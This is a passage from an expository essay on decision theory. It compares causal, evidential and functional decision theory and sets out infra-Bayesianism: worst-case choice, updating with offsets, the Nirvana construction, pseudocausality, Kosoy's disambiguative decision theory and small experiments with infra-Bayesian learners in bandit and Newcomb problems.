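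The appeal to opportunities is less convincing in a case from *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Since the buyer can take only one box, at least one must be full. A causal agent therefore believes that at least one box has a 50% or higher chance of containing $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to the agent, who buys it. But whichever box the agent buys is full only 25% of the time, so the agent loses 25 cents on average. The agent could have avoided any loss by declining, whatever the seller had predicted, so the loss isn't due to a lack of good options. Evidential and functional agents both decline, so the case is a problem for CDT but doesn't favour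 FDT over EDT.

Greene's test doesn't support all of FDT's recommendations either. If the prediction was made before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can causally affect it. Greene says that the experiment then measures the success of whatever produced the agent, not whether the agent is rational. FDT still recommends taking one box. So if the predictor in Bomb died before the man was born, the man can't use Greene's test to defend taking the left box. The test also doesn't cover the father's choice in Schwarz's procreation case. It also requires unlimited thinking time, which no embedded agent has, although Greene allows for a separate test of agents with limited abilities.

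Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that people on all sides say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Sjölander proposes imagining that a theory is imposed on a whole population, perhaps through education, and measuring the average result. For Newcomb's problem, one would also have to specify when the theory is imposed. If everyone learns to take one box before the predictor studies them, they become rich. If they learn it afterwards, everyone who would have taken both boxes loses $1,000.

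### What each side must give up

Someone who accepts FDT has to reject Guaranteed Payoffs and hold that an act can be rational even when the agent knows that another available act would be better for him from now on. If Dai is right, they must also rule out one kind of selfishness.

A causal theorist can keep the principle, but she has to accept that rational agents can sometimes expect to do worse than irrational ones, even when everyone has accurate beliefs and equal abilities. She also has to accept that rational people who can't bind themselves in advance will usually die in Parfit's desert, and that they would be better off becoming irrational if they could. An evidential theorist has to accept the same about the desert. In Newcomb's problem, she can argue for taking one box when the boxes are opaque because one-boxers end up richer, but she has to explain why this stops mattering when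 the boxes are transparent.

Global CDT avoids some of this conflict by evaluating the policy and the act separately. An engineer programming the man before the prediction would make him take the left box. But if the man is free to choose when he sees the bomb, he should take the right box. On this view, FDT's plan fails the third test because it stops being best once the bomb is visible. An FDT agent passes that test only because he still ranks his options as he would have before he saw the bomb.

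## Infra-Bayesian beliefs, worst-case choice and updating

The agents in the previous sections had a probability for everything that mattered to their choice, and FDT agents also had a correct graph. An agent smaller than its world may have neither. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how such an agent can learn and choose. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, writing as Vanessa and Diffractor, introduced the theory in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Infra-Bayesian physicalism builds on it.

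### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability. Each hypothesis in turn gives a probability to everything the learner might observe. As the learner makes observations, it shifts probability towards the hypotheses that best predict them. If the true hypothesis starts with a probability above zero, the learner's predictions will eventually come close to the true probabilities, as long as it keeps following the same policy. Gelb (2025) explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that the learner loses this guarantee when the true hypothesis is missing from the set, which learning theorists call the non-realizable case.

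Gelb's example is a learner that predicts coin tosses, assuming that every toss has the same unknown bias. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, it gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next toss. If the coin strictly alternates, the assumption is false, but the prediction settles at one half, which is the best approximation the learner has. If the coin instead gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the prediction never settles. After the run of 16 heads, the learner gives heads a probability of 2/3, just before 32 tails in a row. After those, it gives tails a probability of about 2/3, just before 64 heads. Each time, it takes about twice as long to correct itself.

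An embedded agent cannot hold an exact model of its world, so the real world is non-realizable for it. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Kosoy explained the problem in terms of computation. A Bayesian agent can only use hypotheses it can compute, so it has "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

A commenter on Gelb's post doubts that a learner must always be able to compute a hypothesis to learn it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every pair is linked, or the size of the largest group in which no pair is linked. Both are hard to compute for large networks, but the learner can identify the function by asking about a network in which every pair is linked. The first function would return the total number of points, and the second would return 1. Someone who replied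 accepts the example but calls such cases contrived, and finds it extremely implausible that anyone could write down a learnable set of hypotheses containing an exact description of the universe. That seems right, although an agent may not need an exact description to choose well.

### Beliefs that leave questions open

Kosoy's example is an infinite sequence of bits. The even-numbered bits are all 0, and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern the agent could compute. A Bayesian agent must also assign probabilities to the odd bits, and these may be badly wrong. Kosoy instead uses a single hypothesis consisting of every probability distribution on which the even bits are certain to be 0. These distributions cover every possibility for the odd bits, so the agent makes no prediction about them. The agent can have a prior over many such hypotheses, and if the world fits one of them, it can learn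 this and use it.

Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which an agent assigns no single probability. For a single yes-or-no event, Kosoy's sets are intervals, such as all the probabilities from 0.3 to 0.45. In general they are convex, meaning they contain every weighted average of their members. The idea of using such sets comes from the older field of imprecise probability. Kosoy and Appel generalised it and applied it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards.

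An infra-Bayesian agent values each policy at its lowest expected value over the agent's set of probability distributions, then follows the maximin rule by choosing the policy whose lowest value is highest. Diffractor and Vanessa call whatever picks the worst distribution "Murphy". If nothing is working against the agent, it will do better than this lowest value.

Gelb compares the two kinds of agent in a betting game. Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. It asks one of them, and the player may answer or decline. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that which question he gets doesn't depend on how he would answer, so he expects to gain 5 cents a round. But Omega knows both answers and can predict what Bob would say. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one he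 will get wrong. Over all rounds, he loses an average of 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1.10 = 47.5 cents.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a set of distributions that covers every way Omega's choice of question might depend on the answers. However she bets, some distribution in the set gives her an expected loss, so she declines. Bob would decline too if he thought it likely enough that Omega was choosing questions to beat him. Ingrid's advantage is that she doesn't have to estimate how likely this is.

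### Scales, offsets and two kinds of mixture

A set of ordinary probability distributions is enough for choosing a policy in advance, but it turns out not to be enough for an agent that updates. Kosoy and Appel therefore attach two numbers to each distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset *b*. Write *f* for the payoff and μ(*f*) for its expected value under μ. The scaled and offset measure gives the payoff this value:

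λ · μ(*f*) + *b*

An infradistribution is a convex set of such measures. The agent also needs a law, which is a map from each policy π to an infradistribution Ψ(π) describing what would happen if the agent followed that policy. (Kosoy and Appel's early posts call this a belief function.) The value of a policy is then:

V(π) = the lowest value of λ · μ(*f*) + *b* among the measures in Ψ(π)

In the simplest case, every scale is 1 and every offset is 0 before the agent observes anything. If the set also contains only one measure, V(π) is ordinary expected utility.

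An agent can combine infradistributions in two ways, which Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) call classical and Knightian mixtures in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Suppose a policy's lowest value is 4 under one hypothesis and 0 under another. In a classical mixture that gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, the agent averages each measure in one hypothesis's set with each measure in the other's, and the policy's lowest value is 2. In a Knightian mixture, the agent pools the two sets without weights, and the lowest value is 0. In Kosoy's version, the agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages across hypotheses using its prior.

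### Updating on a draw from an urn

An urn holds red, black and yellow balls. One third are red, and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The economist Daniel Ellsberg made urns like this famous in 1961, and Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, study updating with a version that rearranges the colours. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins a prize worth 1. If not, the agent bets on black or red, and wins the same prize if the bet is right.

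Let *y* be the proportion of yellow balls, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Before the draw, the agent compares two plans:

Black or yellow: (2/3 − *y*) + *y* = 2/3

Red or yellow: 1/3 + *y*, which is at least 1/3

The agent therefore plans to bet on black if the ball isn't yellow. When it learns that the ball isn't yellow, the obvious way to update is to condition every distribution in the set on that fact. The probability of black becomes (2/3 − *y*)/(1 − *y*), which is 0 if there were no black balls. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1 − *y*), which is at least 1/3. By the maximin rule, the agent now prefers red and abandons its plan, although it has learned only that the plan's condition holds.

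Before the draw, having few black balls did not hurt the agent, because it meant there were more yellow ones. Conditioning drops the value of the yellow balls and leaves only the risk that there are no black ones. The infra-Bayesian update keeps that value in the offset. On each measure, black keeps its original weight of 2/3 − *y*, red keeps 1/3, and the offset becomes *y*, the agent's expected winnings from yellow.

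| | No yellow balls (*y* = 0) | No black balls (*y* = 2/3) | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, each measure conditioned | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, each measure conditioned | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Black, offset carried forward | 2/3 + 0 | 0 + 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red, offset carried forward | 1/3 + 0 | 1/3 + 2/3 | 1/3 |

With the offset, the two bets are worth 2/3 and 1/3, exactly as before the draw, and the agent keeps to its plan.

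The same reasoning works in general. Suppose the agent observes an event L, and let *g* be the payoff its plan would have brought if L had not happened. The agent restricts each measure to L, without scaling it back up, and adds λ times the expected value of *g* outside L to the offset. Each continuation after L then has the same value on the updated measure as the whole plan containing it had on the original one, so the lowest values and the ranking also stay the same. Finally, the agent shifts and rescales all the values so that guaranteed payoffs of 0 and 1 are worth 0 and 1, which doesn't affect the ranking. If the set contains only one measure, the result is ordinary Bayesian updating.

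### What the offset depends on

Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which the right choice depends on what the agent would have done in a situation that did not arise. The agent sees how a fair coin landed and says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in. In COPY, the agent gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, the agent gets 0.5 if the coin landed tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin landed heads, the agent gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

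Suppose the coin lands heads. Either answer gives a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so an agent that simply conditions is indifferent. Suppose also that the agent would have said "tails" if the coin had landed tails. Its offset is then 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" brings the totals to 1 and 0.25, while saying "tails" brings them to 0.5 and 0.75. The lowest total is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent should say "tails". If it would instead have made the mistake of saying "heads" after tails, the offsets are 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The lowest total is then 0.25 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", so it should say "heads".

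An infra-Bayesian agent therefore can't update without knowing its own plan and payoffs. In the urn problem, if yellow paid nothing, the offset would be 0 and the agent would bet on red after hearing the same news. Unlike Bayesian agents, two infra-Bayesian agents with the same prior may be unable to share an updated belief if they want different things.

Hanany and Klibanoff argue that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black when yellow pays nothing, but prefer black when yellow also pays. No single probability for black explains both choices, since the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above. To keep both preferences after hearing "not yellow", a person has to choose red in one case and black in the other, even though the cases now differ only in what yellow would have paid.

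The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described an equivalent way to update in 1993. To compare two options after an event, their agent compares two complete plans that differ only in what happens if the event occurs. They had also derived the maximin rule from axioms in 1989. Hanany and Klibanoff use sets of ordinary probability distributions and keep the agent's plan stable by conditioning only some of them. In the urn problem where yellow pays, their agent would keep only distributions on which black is at least as likely as red. Which distributions it keeps depends on the bets available. They show that with a third bet, paying slightly more than half a prize on either remaining colour, no single updated set preserves the agent's plan both when yellow pays and when it doesn't.

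The infra-Bayesian update passes the third test, since the plan stays best as observations arrive. But it does so in much the same way as FDT, by still counting possibilities that the agent knows did not happen. Someone who thinks the man should pay $100 to avoid the bomb could object here too that the ball isn't yellow, so the payout for a yellow ball shouldn't matter. Kosoy accepts this consequence, and told Filan that counterfactual mugging is a perfect example of how simple conditioning makes an agent abandon its best plan.

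### Is worst-case choice too pessimistic?

An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. The maximin rule may seem to require the agent to plan every action around the possibility of a stroke in the next few seconds, which would be absurd, but it need not. One hypothesis might put a low upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and an agent that learned this hypothesis would assume a probability no higher than that when planning. Similarly, an agent that is unsure whether the odd bits have a pattern can bet on them occasionally and stop if it keeps losing.

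The main reason for the agent to choose by the worst case, rather than the best case or something in between, is that this gives a guarantee. If the agent can learn its set of hypotheses, and the true world fits one of them, then in the long run it gets at least the value that this hypothesis guarantees. Choosing by the best case gives no such minimum. But the guarantee doesn't cover a world that fits none of the agent's hypotheses, and overly vague hypotheses guarantee very little. The theory makes it easier to include a true hypothesis, because hypotheses can be incomplete, but it doesn't specify which ones the agent should start with.

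Some other difficulties of Bayesian learning remain. An agent with a very broad set of hypotheses will still learn slowly, and it may not be able to compute its best policy. It also cannot safely test whether an action would destroy it. Kosoy told Filan in 2021 that they had proved bounds on how quickly infra-Bayesian agents learn, but only in some toy settings.

### Experiments with a small agent

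Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It stores only the corners of its set of measures, because the lowest value always occurs at a corner and the update never creates new corners. They tested it on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, that pay out with different probabilities. With a single measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

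In one test, the first arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process, possibly an adversary, could change the probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm because its lowest possible probability of paying was higher. It would keep doing so even if the first arm had paid more often, because an adversary could be raising that arm's payments to lure the agent. A Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, and with a uniform prior it also chooses the second arm.

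Another test included a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In safe worlds, that was all there was to learn. In risky worlds, the better arm also had some chance of a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agent started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about it. Both used ordinary probabilities for which arm was better. Regret in the table is how much less the agent obtained than the best policy would have.

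| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

When the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong, it kept choosing the trapped arm. A second Bayesian agent, which explored by acting on hypotheses sampled from its beliefs, did only slightly better, with a catastrophe rate of 0.645. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided most of these losses without a prior for risk, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. Each choice of the worse arm loses 0.4 on average, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to 99 such choices.

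These results are evidence that worst-case choice can protect an agent from a bad prior, but greatly reduces performance when there is little danger. They are weaker evidence about non-realizability, because even the misinformed Bayesian agent gave risky worlds a probability of 1%, so the true world was among its hypotheses. The infra-Bayesian agent also knew exactly what kind of trap to look for. Aryal and colleagues tested only small problems in which each round presents the same choice. They leave to future work decisions with several steps, where an agent might be tempted to abandon a plan halfway through.

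## How infra-Bayesian agents choose when they are predicted

An agent cannot fully model a predictor who can simulate it, because if it could work out her prediction, it could do the opposite. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy therefore treats Newcomb's problem as a special case of non-realizability, in which the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about the prediction instead of the graph FDT needs, in which the prediction depends on the agent's function. With one extra assumption, choosing by the worst case makes the infra-Bayesian agent act as though the prediction will be right.

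### The Nirvana construction

In reinforcement learning, a hypothesis usually describes a world that receives an action and returns an observation. It doesn't include the agent's policy, so it can't directly say that a predictor will predict whatever the agent does. Diffractor and Vanessa get around this by writing a separate environment for each policy the agent might follow, in which the predictor has predicted that policy and acts accordingly. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in. If it ever contradicts the prediction, it enters Nirvana, an imaginary state of infinite reward.

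For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, this gives two environments:

| | She predicted one box | She predicted both boxes | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy picks the worst case for the agent, so he never picks Nirvana. The agent therefore values taking one box at $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,000, so it takes one. Without Nirvana, the lowest values would be $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so an agent following the worst-case rule would take both.

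Kosoy defends giving an agent a false belief about infinite rewards by arguing that the agent will never see anything that conflicts with it, because a perfect predictor's predictions never fail. Kosoy told Filan that the idea began as an ad hoc device, but according to a later note to their introduction, it "pops straight out" of the mathematics when the theory is stated elegantly.

The infinite reward works only if policies are deterministic. If an agent could privately toss a coin to choose between one box and two, it would contradict either prediction half the time, and its expected reward would be infinite whatever Murphy did. Diffractor and Vanessa treat a random choice as consulting a random number generator somewhere in the environment, which might be biased or readable by the predictor. This suits an embedded agent, which can't assume its coin is hidden from the rest of the world.

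The construction resembles "playing chicken with the universe", in which an agent immediately takes any action that it can prove it won't take. In both cases, a prediction that the agent won't do something gives the agent an overwhelming reason to do it.

### Measures that sum to less than one

Kosoy and Appel later replaced the infinite reward with a contradiction, representing an impossible branch by an empty set of probability distributions. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so Murphy avoids that branch just as he avoids Nirvana.

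Gelb uses a version with finite numbers and values policies by expected loss. The best possible outcome has a loss of zero, and Murphy picks the largest expected loss. Gelb calls the agent's belief a supracontribution, which is a convex set of measures that may each sum to less than one. Any shortfall from one is the probability of a contradiction. A contradiction adds nothing to the expected loss, so it counts as the best possible outcome.

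XOR blackmail shows how this works when only some branches lead to a contradiction. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. If the predictor expects the agent to refuse, she writes only when there are termites. An agent that pays would then contradict her prediction, but only in that 1% of cases. In the other 99%, no letter comes and it loses nothing. The expected losses are:

| | She predicted "pay" | She predicted "refuse" | Largest loss |
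|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,990 | $0 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The agent refuses, as an FDT agent does. Each of the largest losses is what the agent would lose on average if the predictor were right.

In counterfactual mugging, losses can be measured from the best outcome, winning $10,000. Getting nothing is then a loss of $10,000, and paying $100 is a loss of $10,100. If Omega correctly predicts that the agent would pay, the expected loss is 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050. If Omega wrongly predicts a refusal, heads contributes 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 to the expected loss, and the tails branch is a contradiction. The agent pays because the largest expected loss from paying is $5,050, compared with $10,000 from refusing. But if the agent pays, the correct prediction is only $50 worse for it than the false one. With finite losses, nothing ensures that Murphy will always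 prefer the correct prediction.

### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal laws

A law specifies what the agent believes would happen under each policy. Laws differ in how the world can depend on the policy:

- **Causal:** The world responds only to the actions the agent has taken so far. The law amounts to a set of ordinary environments.
- **Pseudocausal:** The agent has a single belief about complete histories, which doesn't mention its policy. To evaluate a policy, it deletes every history in which it acts differently from that policy. Its choice can therefore be relevant to things it doesn't cause, such as whether a letter arrives, but only by making some histories contradictory.
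- **Acausal:** The belief covers policies and histories together. The world can respond to anything about the policy, including what it would do in a situation that never arises.

Kosoy gives two tests for problems in which each policy leads to a single probability distribution over outcomes. An outcome fits a policy if the agent acts in it as the policy prescribes. A problem is causal in form if every outcome that fits two policies has the same probability under both. A problem is pseudocausal if, whenever all the possible outcomes of one policy also fit a second policy, both policies lead to the same distribution. Any problem that is causal in form is also pseudocausal.

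| Problem | An outcome that fits both policies | Its probability | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | None | | Causal in form |
| Counterfactual mugging | Heads, and Omega gives $10,000 | 1/2 if the agent would pay, 0 if it would refuse | Pseudocausal |
| XOR blackmail | Termites and no letter | 1% if the agent would pay, 0 if it would refuse | Pseudocausal |
| Transparent Newcomb, perfect predictor | The box is empty, and the agent takes both | 0 if it would leave the $1,000 on seeing a full box, 1 if it would not | Acausal |

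Newcomb's problem passes the causal test only because the agent's act reveals its whole policy. Someone could describe the problem as a world in which taking one box produces a million dollars. A causal theorist would object that the act doesn't produce the money, but the agent would see the same results under either description.

Counterfactual mugging fails the causal test but passes the pseudocausal one. An agent whose policy is to pay will pay if the coin lands tails, which is inconsistent with a policy of refusing. Murphy therefore can't treat that agent as one that refuses without causing a contradiction if the coin lands tails.

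### Transparent boxes

In the transparent Newcomb problem, a perfect predictor puts $1 million in a box only if she predicts that the agent will leave the other box's $1,000 behind on seeing the million. Suppose the agent's policy is to take only the million if it is there, and both boxes if it is missing. Murphy can pick the environment in which the predictor wrongly predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the million. The predictor then leaves the box empty, and the agent takes both. Because the agent never sees a full box, it never contradicts her prediction. This policy's worst-case value is therefore $1,000, the same as for always taking both boxes.

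The agent is indifferent between these policies, although one would actually earn $1,000,000 and the other $1,000. Every policy has a definite value, as the first test requires, but that value can be wrong. Kosoy adds that in some variants the agent strictly prefers a worse policy.

The agent does better if the predictor responds to what it would do on seeing an empty box. Suppose she leaves the box empty only if she predicts that the agent would then take both boxes. The agent can plan to take only the empty box in that case. Doing so would contradict her prediction, so Murphy can't select an environment where the agent sees an empty box. The agent therefore finds the box full and takes both, for $1,001,000. This problem is not strictly pseudocausal, but the agent's best policy rules out the prediction that would leave the box empty.

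MacAskill's Bomb has the same structure if the simulation also saw a bomb. The predictor puts a bomb in the left box only if it predicts that the agent won't take that box, so an agent that would take it despite seeing the bomb contradicts the prediction. An infra-Bayesian agent with this model therefore takes the left box, and anyone who thinks FDT is wrong about Bomb should object to this agent's choice for the same reason.

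Kosoy defends pseudocausality as a fairness condition, a limit on which problems we should expect an agent to solve. A real agent is never certain which problem it faces, so if it saw something impossible under its model, it should conclude that it was in a different problem. This reply is reasonable for perfect predictors, which nobody is likely to meet. But the theory still doesn't reproduce FDT's reasoning, which leads to the same choice in transparent Newcomb whether the predictor is perfect or very good.

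### Why noise helps

Now suppose that the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, with probability ε, when she expects the agent to take both. If Murphy wrongly predicts that the agent would take both, the box is still full with probability ε, in which case the agent takes only that box and reaches Nirvana. Any chance of an infinite reward makes the expected value infinite, so Murphy has to predict correctly. Leaving the $1,000 is then worth $1,000,000, and always taking both is worth $1,000 + ε × $1,000,000. The agent leaves the $1,000 as long as ε is below 0.999. The predictor's mistakes make the problem pseudocausal, because the agent has some chance of seeing a full box under every policy.

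With finite losses, noise is not enough in a single round. Suppose ε is 1% and losses are measured from the best outcome of $1,001,000. If Murphy wrongly predicts that the agent would take both boxes, the agent loses $1,000,000 in 99% of cases. The remaining 1% is a contradiction that adds no loss, so the expected loss is $990,000. An agent that always takes both boxes has the same expected loss, because it loses nothing in the 1% of cases where it sees a full box.

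Repetition breaks the tie because one contradiction rules out a whole history, including the earlier rounds. Each false prediction therefore leaves Murphy with only 99% of the measure he had before. In the table, he chooses the number of false predictions that maximizes the average loss.

| Rounds | Largest loss per round, leaving the $1,000 when the box is full | Largest loss per round, always taking both |
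|---|---|---|
| 1 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| 2 | $980,100 | $990,000 |
| 100 | about $366,000 | $990,000 |
| 1,000 | about $37,000 | $990,000 |

Over 1,000 rounds, Murphy does best by mispredicting about 100 times. If he mispredicts more often, the measure he loses outweighs the extra damage. As the number of rounds grows, the loss from leaving the $1,000 falls towards $1,000, which is the loss when every prediction is right.

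### Gelb's theorem for repeated problems

Gelb generalises this reasoning. A problem has a fixed number of steps, a loss between 0 and 1, and a rule that gives the probability of each observation, based on the agent's policy and what it has seen so far. The agent faces the same problem again and again. In Gelb's model, the state of the world consists of a predicted policy and the observations made so far in the current round. It changes as follows:

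1. At the start of each round, the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which policy the predictor has predicted.
2. If the agent acts as predicted, the problem's own rule gives the probabilities of the next observation.
3. If the agent does anything else, the measure drops to zero.
4. When the round ends, the prediction is open again.

The theorem assumes a finite number of possible observations. It also requires an optimal policy such that any other policy is also optimal if all its possible outcomes are consistent with the first policy. Gelb calls this second requirement pseudocausality, but it is weaker than Kosoy's condition of the same name. Transparent Newcomb satisfies Gelb's condition in the version where the predictor decides whether to fill the box based on what the agent would do if it saw the box empty. The usual version with a perfect predictor satisfies neither condition.

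Losses in later rounds count for less, by a factor of γ per round. The theorem is about the limit as γ approaches 1, where the agent cares about distant rounds almost as much as the present one. In this limit, the lowest loss achievable in the model approaches the lowest loss achievable in the real problem. If a family of policies, one for each γ, approaches the lowest achievable loss in the model, it also does so in the real problem.

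The proof extends the argument from the noisy boxes. Suppose the agent follows the optimal policy named in the condition. If a prediction makes this policy do worse than it really would, the condition ensures that some of the measure is lost to contradiction. Because there are only finitely many such predictions to consider, at most a fixed fraction *c* < 1 of the measure survives each one. After *m* such rounds, at most *c*ᵐ is left. Murphy can therefore use only a limited number of these rounds, and they hardly affect the average over a long enough future.

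The theorem is about which policies are best for an agent that already has this model, and doesn't guarantee that an agent will arrive at the model. Gelb concludes that an agent with the model among its hypotheses must learn to take one box in repeated Newcomb problems if it is to have low regret. Because the theorem's result holds in the limit, it guarantees nothing for an agent that meets a predictor only once.

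### Kosoy's comparison with functional decision theory

Kosoy has since restated the theory without mentioning predictors or Nirvana, calling it disambiguative decision theory (DDT). The agent starts with one belief about outcomes, including what it will do itself. To evaluate a policy, it deletes every outcome that doesn't fit the policy, keeps the rest at their original weights and takes the largest expected loss:

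FDT: loss(π) = the expected value of *L* under K(π)

DDT: loss(π) = the largest value of θ(1_π · *L*) among the measures θ in the agent's belief

Here *L* is the loss, and K(π) is the probability distribution that FDT's counterfactual assigns to policy π. The factor 1_π is 1 for outcomes that fit the policy and 0 for all others. DDT needs only one belief, rather than the separate counterfactual for every policy that FDT needs.

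Evidential decision theory also starts from one belief, but it divides by the probability of the act. In the cosmic ray problem, an agent is 99.9% sure that it will take $1 rather than $100. It thinks it would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray had hit it, which would leave it $900 worse off. Measured from the best outcome of $100, taking the $1 is a loss of $99 and taking the $100 is a loss of $1,000. An evidential agent compares these losses and takes the $1. A DDT agent first multiplies them by the probabilities of the acts, 0.999 and 0.001, which gives about $99 and $1. It then takes the $100, so its belief that it would take the $1 can't be self-confirming.

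To compare DDT with FDT, Kosoy builds the DDT agent's belief by pooling the distributions K(π) for all policies. If a problem is causal in form, the two theories agree immediately. If it is stable, Kosoy's term for meeting the condition in Gelb's theorem, they agree once the problem has been repeated enough times. Problems closer to being unstable need more repetitions.

A game that Kosoy calls self-coordination shows why repetition is necessary. Omega tosses a coin and shows it to the agent, which presses button A, B or C. Button C always pays $3. A and B pay $4 if Omega predicts that the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise. An FDT agent can get $4 by pressing A whichever way the coin lands.

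A loss here is the amount by which a payoff falls short of $4. If a DDT agent always presses A, Murphy can suppose that its policy is to press A on heads and B on tails. On heads, the agent presses A and loses $4. On tails, pressing A contradicts the supposed policy, so tails adds no loss. The largest expected loss is therefore 0.5 × $4 = $2. If the agent always presses C, the largest expected loss is $1, so it prefers C in a single round. Over *n* rounds, the largest average loss is $2/*n* for always pressing A and still $1 for always pressing C. The two policies are therefore equal over two rounds, and A is better over three or more.

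The single-round choice also depends on where the agent sets zero on its loss scale. If we add more than $2 to every loss in this game, the DDT agent will press A in a single round, whereas the same change would not affect an agent that maximises ordinary expected utility. The extra loss counts in full when Omega predicts correctly, but only half as much when half the measure has gone to a contradiction. Kosoy suspects that this dependence may be an unavoidable consequence of learning but has not worked out why.

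As the added amount grows without limit, DDT becomes an idealised version of itself. In any stable problem, every policy this version ranks best is also best according to FDT, even without repetition. However, its choice can change abruptly when the probability of a contradiction rises from zero to a tiny value, and Kosoy thinks this makes it incompatible with learning. The infinite Nirvana reward has the same discontinuity.

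### Is this functional decision theory?

Kosoy told Filan that updateless decision theory, which Kosoy considers much the same as FDT, had no complete mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism. Gelb describes the infra-Bayesian theory as an approximation to FDT, with the advantage that a learning agent could run it as code.

In plain Newcomb, the Nirvana construction just reproduces EDT. An evidential agent that gave no probability to a wrong prediction would compare the same two outcomes and also take one box. Counterfactual mugging, which defenders cite as a case where the theories differ, shows only that the infra-Bayesian agent is updateless. An evidential agent that has seen the coin refuses to pay, but one that chose its policy before the toss would pay too. The cosmic ray problem is better evidence of a difference, because the agent has nothing to observe before choosing.

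Kosoy's theorem establishes DDT's equivalence to FDT only for repeated, stable problems. Self-coordination and transparent Newcomb show that the theories can differ on other problems. The proof also constructs the DDT agent's belief from FDT's counterfactuals, so it shows that the agent chooses well if its belief has the right form, but not how to find the right counterfactuals. DDT's advantage is that an agent might be able to learn the belief DDT uses, whereas nobody knows how an agent would learn FDT's graph.

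Kosoy thinks FDT is ill-defined at a deeper level, which makes it an odd standard for judging another theory. Kosoy therefore suggests asking whether an agent would benefit from binding itself in advance. An evidential agent would benefit from doing so in XOR blackmail, as would a causal agent in Newcomb's problem. An agent following idealised DDT would gain nothing from binding itself in any pseudocausal problem of this kind.

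### Learners in Newcomb's problem

Ordinary learning methods are not enough in environments that respond to an agent's policy. Aryal and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bell and colleagues of value-based reinforcement learners, which estimate the reward from each action and favour the action with the highest estimate. In these environments, such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose actions still look best to an agent already following it. It may never settle on the optimal policy.

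Suppose the clear box contains $1 and the opaque box contains either $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the learner's probability *p* of taking only the opaque box, and puts $10 in it with probability *p*. Taking only the opaque box then earns an average of 10*p* dollars, and taking both earns 10*p* + 1. The learner finds that taking both earns $1 more whatever *p* is, so it shifts towards taking both. It ends up with $1 per round, while an agent that always took only the opaque box would get $10.

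Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent with the same prizes. Their predictor had an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. She predicted one box with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so a perfect predictor matched the agent's own probability, while one with an accuracy of 0.5 guessed at random. The agent's average reward works out as:

11 − 10α + *p*(20α − 11)

When α is above 0.55, the second term is positive, so the agent should always take one box. Below 0.55 it should always take both, and at exactly 0.55 every policy earns $5.50. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at each accuracy and earned the corresponding reward. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach also found the best policies in versions of Death in Damascus and a coordination game, some of which require random choices.

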